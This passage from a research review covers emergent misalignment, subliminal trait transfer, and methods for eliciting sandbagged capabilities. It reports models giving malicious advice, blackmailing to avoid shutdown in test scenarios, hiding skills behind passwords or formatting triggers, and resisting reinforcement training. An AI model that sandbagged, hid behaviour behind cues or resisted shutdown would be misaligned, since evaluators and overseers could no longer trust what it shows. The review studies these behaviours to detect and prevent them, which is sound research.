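| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
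|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores, so part of their decline probably comes from the fine-tuning itself and not from the security holes. None of the four models got measurably worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which makes it unlikely that training on insecure code had simply made them less capable overall.

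Training a model on wrong answers in other fields can have the same effect as training it on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the eight sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank", followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

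Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement fine-tuning. They trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A grader's score carries much less information than a written answer, yet the model still became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. This suggests the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could easily strengthen. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

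All of these datasets were artificial. When Wang and colleagues trained on bad answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Training data can also cause misalignment without containing anything objectionable. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used examples that were all appropriate in their own setting but taught behaviour that was wrong in another, so checking them one by one would not have revealed the problem. In the tests on gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

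### Why the change spreads

One explanation is that narrow fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from the text it first trains on, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. Bad medical advice and code with hidden security holes fit a villain better than a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on them shifts the model towards the villain.

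Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that training on bad advice had weakened. The feature that weakened most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies, and restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models.

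Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates the features responsible for the misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that a general change of character should show up everywhere, and it doesn't. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the training prompts, then measured how far its activity on each new question was from that average. The greater this distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The mean rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting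 the data in a different format with the same content, such as turning bad medical advice into Python functions, cut misalignment by about half on average.

This is good evidence against a simple switch from one character to another. It doesn't rule out personas, because a model could learn to adopt a villainous persona mainly in settings that resemble its training. OpenAI's intervention results are also hard to explain without something like a persona feature, at least in GPT-4o. But Li and colleagues found that such features may not transfer between datasets. In one open-weight model, they examined the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. Removing that direction from the version trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

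### Misalignment that appears only on cue

If the effect is strongest in settings that resemble the training data, a model could pass a general test and still misbehave in those settings. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues looked for such cases by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Several of the researchers had worked on the original experiment.

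The researchers first mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With that prompt, 25.0% of the answers were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

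The cue can also be a topic. Another experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

These results complicate Wang and colleagues' report that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. After Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, it appeared aligned on the standard questions. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, which is a low rate but about ten times the rate without the prompt.

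One of the original controls also produced more misalignment than it had first appeared to. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing material for a class. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind.

A prompt used during training can affect when the resulting misalignment appears. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction explains the bad behaviour, training should be less likely to make the model malicious by default. The technique greatly reduces misalignment on ordinary prompts. But in GPT-4.1, some harmless system prompts brought the misalignment back,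 including one that told the model to be truth-seeking. Those prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

A small amount of data can create the hidden character. Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset with 90 harmless-looking personal answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 unrelated examples. Each of the 90 questions includes an instruction to answer in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name with that instruction.

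### The same behaviour from a prompt

Afonin and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) that narrow examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned. Each prompt gave example questions with harmful answers, followed by a new question with its answer left blank. In the first version of the paper, leading models gave misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time with 64 examples, depending on the model and dataset, and as much as 58% of the time with 256 examples.

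Such a prompt both shows the model harmful text and invites it to continue in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the two. They presented eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, then asked 64 questions, mostly about other things.

When the advice was formatted as documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. When it was formatted as earlier answers, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. Removing every question related to money or danger hardly changed these differences. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad, and Gemini advised cutting off existing friends and family to force a "sink-or-swim" adjustment.

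Explicitly asking the model to continue in the same style had an even larger effect. When the harmful financial advice came as documents, the request raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68.0%. The same request after safe advice produced no misaligned answers, so the effect required both the harmful advice and the request.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, about 11 points for financial advice. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and no consistent effect in a set of smaller open-weight models, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts because the model refused more often. This differs from what Afonin and colleagues found with 256 examples, possibly because they tested different models.

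Gemini's 30% can't be compared directly with the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported for fine-tuned GPT-4o, because the models, questions and graders all differ. Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison using four open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They used three methods to make each model misbehave: fine-tuning it on insecure code, giving it a system prompt telling it to be evil, and including eight evil answers in the prompt. They then asked each version 2,000 questions that real people had put to chatbots, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

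| Method | Mean evil score | Correlation with distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The simplest way to make a model evil was to instruct it to be evil in a prompt. Only the trained models consistently became less evil as questions moved away from the training data. Results for the two kinds of prompt varied widely between models, so their averages don't establish a pattern for prompting.

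However, Li and colleagues gave the three methods different material. The prompt contained openly evil answers to general questions, while the training data contained only code. A model that continues a series of evil answers is much less surprising than one that becomes evil after learning to write insecure code. A fair comparison of prompting and training would put the insecure code itself in the prompt.

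Misalignment from a prompt is also easy to remove, at least in Gemini. Liu and colleagues put the harmful advice and an instruction to imitate it in the user's message, which made 40% to 56% of the answers misaligned. When they added a system message saying that this text was untrusted evidence, they got no misaligned answers in 105 attempts under each of four conditions. They didn't test this defence against attackers who adapt to it.

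### A trait passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, the training data at least shows the model doing something bad. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems to have no connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they repeated on open-weight models:

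1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", the same model without the system prompt, on what remains.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. They saw the effect for only a few animals with the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

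Putting the teacher's numbers in a prompt instead of training on them did not transfer the preference to the student. This suggests that the model cannot decode the preference from the numbers. Training instead adjusts the student's weights to make it produce the same numbers as the teacher, and those weights also affect what it says about animals.

That explains why the student and teacher usually need to start as the same model. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher then changes by a small amount $\Delta$ that gives it the trait. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some input, which can be about anything. Let $J$ be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the loss is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by approximately

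$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \langle \delta, \Delta \rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student partly towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. A student that started from different weights has a different $J$, and $\Delta$ has no particular meaning for it, so matching the teacher's numbers need not give it the teacher's love of cats.

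Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It covers only one small training step, and a step partly in the right direction doesn't guarantee that the trait appears. The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the procedure above only the teacher's prompt is different. That procedure is an unusual form of context distillation, because the answers that teach the student to behave as if it had the teacher's prompt never mention the prompt's subject.

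Nief and colleagues think the effect is much more fragile than it first appeared. Qwen2.5-7B normally mentions wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% with a LoRA adapter of rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the transfer disappeared. It also largely disappeared when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training, much like misalignment that appears only when a trigger is present. Llama 3.1 never picked up a preference.

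It is unclear whether this explains the results on OpenAI's models. The transfer was reliable there, and Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's service as training all the weights, which would count against Nief and colleagues' explanation. But Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its procedure, so external researchers can't settle the question by changing the size of an adapter.

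### Training for good behaviour

If training on bad advice about cars can make a model malicious, training on a small amount of good advice might make it better behaved in general. Anthropic has tried this on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

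The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the tests, in which it faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with a system prompt that encouraged the model to think about its ethical obligations, and removed that prompt before training. This brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second set it also explained why.

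Even so, these models did not improve on broader automated audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

A dataset in which the user has the ethical problem and the model only gives advice carried over better. It reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios had, with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a broad audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

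Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, a method close to the one Slocum and colleagues used for false facts. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefit lasted through later reinforcement fine-tuning. Such documents can also influence what a model learns from other data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values.

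All of these experiments compare one training set with another. They don't show how Claude would have behaved with the constitution or the ethical instructions left in its prompt, so they are evidence about which training carries over, but they aren't evidence that prompting couldn't do the same.

Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread beyond the training data. Training on test-like scenarios didn't improve the broader audits, but training on good advice to users carried over to a very different kind of test. Bad behaviour also weakens in situations less like the training data.

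### Which changes need training

Fine-tuning and prompting can both make a model misbehave broadly from narrow examples, and a prompt can do it with eight examples. A system prompt that tells a model to be evil had a stronger effect than insecure code in the four models that Li and colleagues compared. So withholding fine-tuning doesn't stop customers from making a model misbehave broadly, although some recent models resist the examples that work on Gemini.

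Subliminal learning is the best candidate for a change that only training can produce. Putting the same numbers in the prompt had no effect, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference between training and prompting. The mechanism also suggests that prompting would fail, because the trait depends on how the student model's own weights produce the numbers, and reading the numbers doesn't change those weights. The main doubt is how often subliminal learning happens outside OpenAI's models.

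For emergent misalignment, the amount of data may matter more. Betley and colleagues trained on 6,000 examples, while most of the prompts contained between eight and 256. But more examples didn't strengthen the effect in Gemini, and 128 had no consistent effect in the smaller open-weight models, so a longer prompt would probably not have matched fine-tuning in those cases. Two experiments are missing. One would compare fine-tuning and prompting with equal data, and the 90 answers about Hitler would suit it because they fit easily in a prompt. The other would give one model the same insecure code by both methods, which for a closed model requires a fine-tuning service or the developer's help.

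Changes made by fine-tuning also persist after the training examples are gone. A developer worried about a harmful prompt can read it, delete it or put a warning in front of it. With a fine-tuned model, anyone who doesn't know what the training data looked like has to guess which questions will bring out the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found their cues largely because they knew what training data to imitate.

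## Finding abilities that prompts do not reveal

A hidden cue can also control a skill. A model might do badly on a test unless its prompt contains a particular phrase, and an evaluator who doesn't know the phrase may conclude that the model lacks the skill. If the skill is breaking into computer networks, that mistake could lead the developer to release a dangerous model. Researchers have deliberately built models like this to learn which methods reveal hidden skills. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on a single correct answer often restored most of the skill.

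### Why a prompted score is a lower bound

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ scores $s(x,\theta)$ on a task when the evaluator uses prompt $x$. Nobody can try every prompt, so the evaluator tries some set $T$ and reports the best result. Luck aside,

$$\max_{x \in T} s(x,\theta) \;\le\; \max_{x} s(x,\theta)$$

The left side is the measured score, and the right side is what the model can do with the best possible prompt. A high score proves that the model can do the task, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't, because a prompt outside $T$ might work.

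A definition of capability has to limit which prompts count, because some prompts supply the skill themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator can reasonably ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not paste in a French-English dictionary. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know any prompt that works.

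A model can score below its ability for ordinary reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Safety training, or an attempt to delete dangerous knowledge, can also make an ability harder to reach without removing it. Sandbagging is a more worrying possibility. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines it as strategic underperformance during evaluation, as distinct from ordinary failure or refusal. It could arise from what a model learned in training, or a developer could build it in to deceive auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

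Fine-tuning lets the evaluator search over $\theta$ as well as $x$. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes it as one of two common approaches, along with prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model. With fine-tuning, however, the score may partly reflect something the model learned during the test.

### Locking a skill behind a password

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know, and few such models occur naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made their own, which they called password-locked models. They collected good answers to a set of problems from a strong model and poor answers from a much smaller one. Then they trained a model to give the good answers when the prompt contained a password and the poor answers otherwise.

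The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the training examples with poor answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so that the model would respond only to the right one.

The score with the password shows what the model can really do, and the score without it is what an evaluator would see. A method of elicitation has to close the gap without using the password. The share of the gap it recovers is

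$$\frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The demonstrations for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise.

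More demonstrations could not make up for poor ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own hidden level. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. In the code explanation task, the locked model stayed well below its hidden level even after training on good reference explanations, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. Training on the strong model's own explanations brought it very close to that level.

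Training on one subject often unlocked others. After training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, the model recovered its performance in the other areas. A model locked on both programming and mathematics improved at both after training on either. This held even when each subject had its own password, although the results varied between subjects on MMLU.

These experiments tested how well fine-tuning works once prompting has failed, so they don't show that prompting is a weak method in general. The researchers trained the models to ignore ordinary prompts and, on MMLU, to give poor answers even after a correct example. They also made no special effort to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training.

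### When nobody can write the right answer

An evaluator may have no good demonstrations, especially if the model is better at the task than the people testing it. An evaluator who can still tell good answers from bad ones can use reinforcement fine-tuning. The simplest of several versions that Greenblatt and colleagues tried is expert iteration. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems once each, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this 50 times.

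If 1% of the model's answers are right, about six of the 64 selected answers will be right. The training data is then ten times as accurate as the model, so the model should do better in the next round. But if only one answer in 10,000 is right, most rounds will contain no right answers, and the selected answers will be a random sample of wrong ones.

In programming and code explanation, the model recovered most of its hidden performance, as long as the answers it had learned to give were not too poor. It recovered less in mathematics, because the small model it imitated hardly ever solved a problem. A model locked to produce random tokens produced almost nothing that training could reward. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped.

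Even these results may overstate how well reinforcement fine-tuning works. The small model had been trained to imitate the strong one, so even its failures were attempts at the task. A model that was really sandbagging might never produce a good answer. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in this way and found that the models could resist reinforcement fine-tuning on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

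### Ranking the methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models to compare prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity as it runs. They also made a tougher lock with circuit breaking, which diverts the model's internal activity whenever it begins to use the protected skill. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that Hofstätter's team could recover hidden skills with both prompting and fine-tuning, but not with steering. On programming tasks only fine-tuning worked, and the team recommended it.

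Le and colleagues dispute the result on steering. Their explanation is that a password lock works like a gate. Let $h$ be the model's internal activity at some layer, and $v$ a direction of length 1 that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of $v$ to $h$. Le and colleagues instead replace the model's position along $v$ with a chosen value $t^\star$:

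$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^\star v$$

In one small Qwen model, the value was −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. As the researchers raised it from −28, accuracy stayed low until about +31, 61% of the way to the unlocked value, and then jumped. Setting the value to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the accuracy gap, while setting it to +68 recovered nearly all of it. Across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. It also worked on two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but recovered only 44% of the gap on a third. The method failed against circuit breaking.

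This method is a limited alternative to fine-tuning because it requires knowing what the model's activity looks like when it answers honestly. In the main tests, the researchers learned this by running the model with its password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. If the evaluator has some correct answers, fine-tuning is still more practical.

### An auditing game

These researchers all knew that their models had hidden abilities. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could find such models without being told which they were (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team of similar size had to identify those two and the tests on which they sandbagged.

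The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses. One sandbagger, Cedar, did badly on most of them. The red team had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by matching its full probability distribution for each next token. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises. Its "password" was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the text that described the available tools.

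The red team gave some models odd habits as decoys. To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model. This rule probably led the blue team to exaggerate its confidence.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, without training | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
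| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; Llama 3.1 8B padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team could spend 160 hours of work reading transcripts, prompting the models and probing their internal activity. They assessed one of the five models correctly, and reported that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

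Much of what misled the blue team came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. But harmless models improved too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Transcripts were no more reliable. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the smaller model it imitated, while Yew's seemed suspicious because the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

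Probes for deception pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, which caused false alarms on Baobab. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune. For each test, they took one transcript of Claude solving a problem and trained the model on it many times. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been holding back most. With Maple, this gave the team two correct answers, but they ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. After the game, the researchers found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

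Demonstrations from a different test were less reliable. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but similar training did not work on Oak, which had no lock to remove on the other tests. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also did not improve their scores, although earlier researchers had some success with this method.

Training was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on the science questions after training on one demonstration, and the blue team continued to suspect it. The weak reference model, which the team knew to be harmless, also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. An evaluator who sees a score rise after training therefore can't tell whether the model was sandbagging or the earlier prompts had failed to bring out its ability.

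Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look into training on the evaluation tasks, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. For tasks where nobody can write a good example answer, such as open-ended research, they suggest reinforcement fine-tuning if the results can be judged. The AI Security Institute's shorter account, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

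### Did the training reveal a skill or teach it?

Training on one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. If the password shows Oak's full ability, the training must have added to it. Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password.

Part of the difference may come from how the blue team measured improvement. They saved the model at many stages of training and picked the version with the highest evaluation score, which favours lucky results. The demonstration may also have taught Oak something simple but useful, such as how to call its tools correctly.

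Noughts and crosses is a clear case of teaching. After one demonstration, most of the models won or drew nearly every game. Their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could repeat the winning sequence it had just seen.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to separate the two cases by measuring how much a model has to learn from the training data. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on the $i$-th example just before it trains on that example, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The measure is

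$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses has a loss of 2 bits per question. If it answers everything correctly after one example, its total loss is 2 bits. If its loss falls steadily to zero over 500 examples, the total is about 500 bits. Two bits can't describe a body of knowledge, but they can be enough to indicate which of several known skills to use. The toy model in the first section that had learned four tasks, for example, needed only a signal to choose between them.

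Experiments support the general idea. In *Bits That Count*, when a model already had an ability, a few bits of information from a single example were often enough to reach a large part of its best performance. Eliciting an existing ability and teaching a new one followed different patterns as the amount of data grew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap.

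When one demonstration produces a large improvement across hundreds of varied problems, the model probably had most of the ability already. The inference is weaker when a test rewards one trick, as noughts and crosses did. A model that fails because it doesn't write "The answer is" before its answer will also improve very quickly, even though no ability was hidden. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

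The distinction matters when the public can only prompt the model, because counting a skill that the evaluator taught it then overstates the danger. If users can fine-tune the model, they can teach it the same skill, so the score after training is the relevant one. Before releasing its open-weight models, OpenAI followed this reasoning and trained test versions to be as dangerous as it could make them.

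### Planted skills and real ones

Fine-tuning may be good at removing a password lock because the lock is a simple rule trained into a finished model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this objection on small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models were locked after they had learned the task, and others learned the task and the lock together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small.

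That answers only part of the objection. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their models had been trained to give excellent answers on exactly these tasks, so the hidden skill was easy to bring out. An ability that a model picked up incidentally and has never used for the task in question might take more data.

Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning and add that a real sandbagger might adapt to resist elicitation. They also think their models may have been unrealistically hard to detect. Training had made Cedar underperform automatically, so it didn't need to decide when to do so. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and might do this in written reasoning that an evaluator could read. In a practice game before the main one, the blue team caught a model that had learned to sandbag from instructions to do badly,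 because it made obviously deliberate mistakes.

Taylor and Bloom describe another model, Willow, which wasn't ready in time for the game. It too learned from instructions to underperform, and was then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to remove the obvious signs. Taylor and Bloom expect Willow to be more aware of its own sandbagging than Cedar or Oak, and have invited other researchers to test it.

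Le and colleagues came somewhat closer to natural sandbagging. They used reinforcement fine-tuning to make a small model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, rather than in response to a fixed password. The model got 85% of questions right normally and 4% when the prompt contained an unfamiliar hint of evaluation. Their method recovered 99% of that gap. But the internal direction that unlocked a password-locked model didn't unlock one that was merely prompted to do badly, even when both were suppressing the same knowledge. Success against one kind of sandbagging is therefore weak evidence about another, and no one has yet tried these methods on a model known to have started sandbagging by itself.

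## Task performance and cost: better prompts against more training

Most customers want a model to answer support emails or fix code reliably and cheaply, rather than to reveal hidden abilities. OpenAI has told developers that prompting is now the cheaper and faster way to do this (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Recent experiments support this for tasks where a written instruction can correct the model's mistakes. But some companies with one heavily used product have trained their own models, and report results close to or better than those of prompted frontier models at a much lower price.

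### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Improving a prompt by hand means reading the model's mistakes, guessing what caused them and rewriting the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and the method works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a starting prompt, some example tasks, a way to score answers and a budget of trial runs. GEPA sets part of the examples aside for validation.
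2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and runs it on a few examples. It records the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers.
3. The scoring program returns a number for each answer and, where possible, an explanation in words, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the records and the explanations, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
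5. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same examples. If the score rises, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the validation examples.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

One of the test systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line telling the model to use the question and a summary of the first search's results to write a query. GEPA turned it into a long set of instructions that tell the model to look for whatever is still missing and not to paraphrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

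A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck refining one approach. GEPA keeps every prompt that achieves the top score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks a prompt to revise at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each leads. If prompt A leads on six examples and prompt B on four, GEPA revises B 40% of the time, even if B's average is much lower. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

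### GEPA against reinforcement fine-tuning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement fine-tuning. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO had 24,000 trial runs on each task. A trial run means running the system once on one example and scoring the result.

| Task | Before | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
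| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
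| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, and GRPO gained 3.7. The GRPO runs in the table trained a LoRA adapter, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

Most of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to search in stages. On the other four tasks its average lead is less than one point, and on AIME it finished six points behind, though AIME has only 30 problems. This pattern makes sense because a model can immediately follow a one-sentence instruction like "Search for the region, not the parish", while it's much harder to write one that makes a small model good at competition mathematics.

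The comparison also changes two things at once. GEPA stores what it learns in text instead of weights, and it gets explanations of what went wrong, while GRPO gets only scores. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a richer critique could improve the search whether the system stores the result in text or in weights. Also, 24,000 runs is not a lot for reinforcement learning; Agrawal and colleagues themselves mention projects that used hundreds of thousands.

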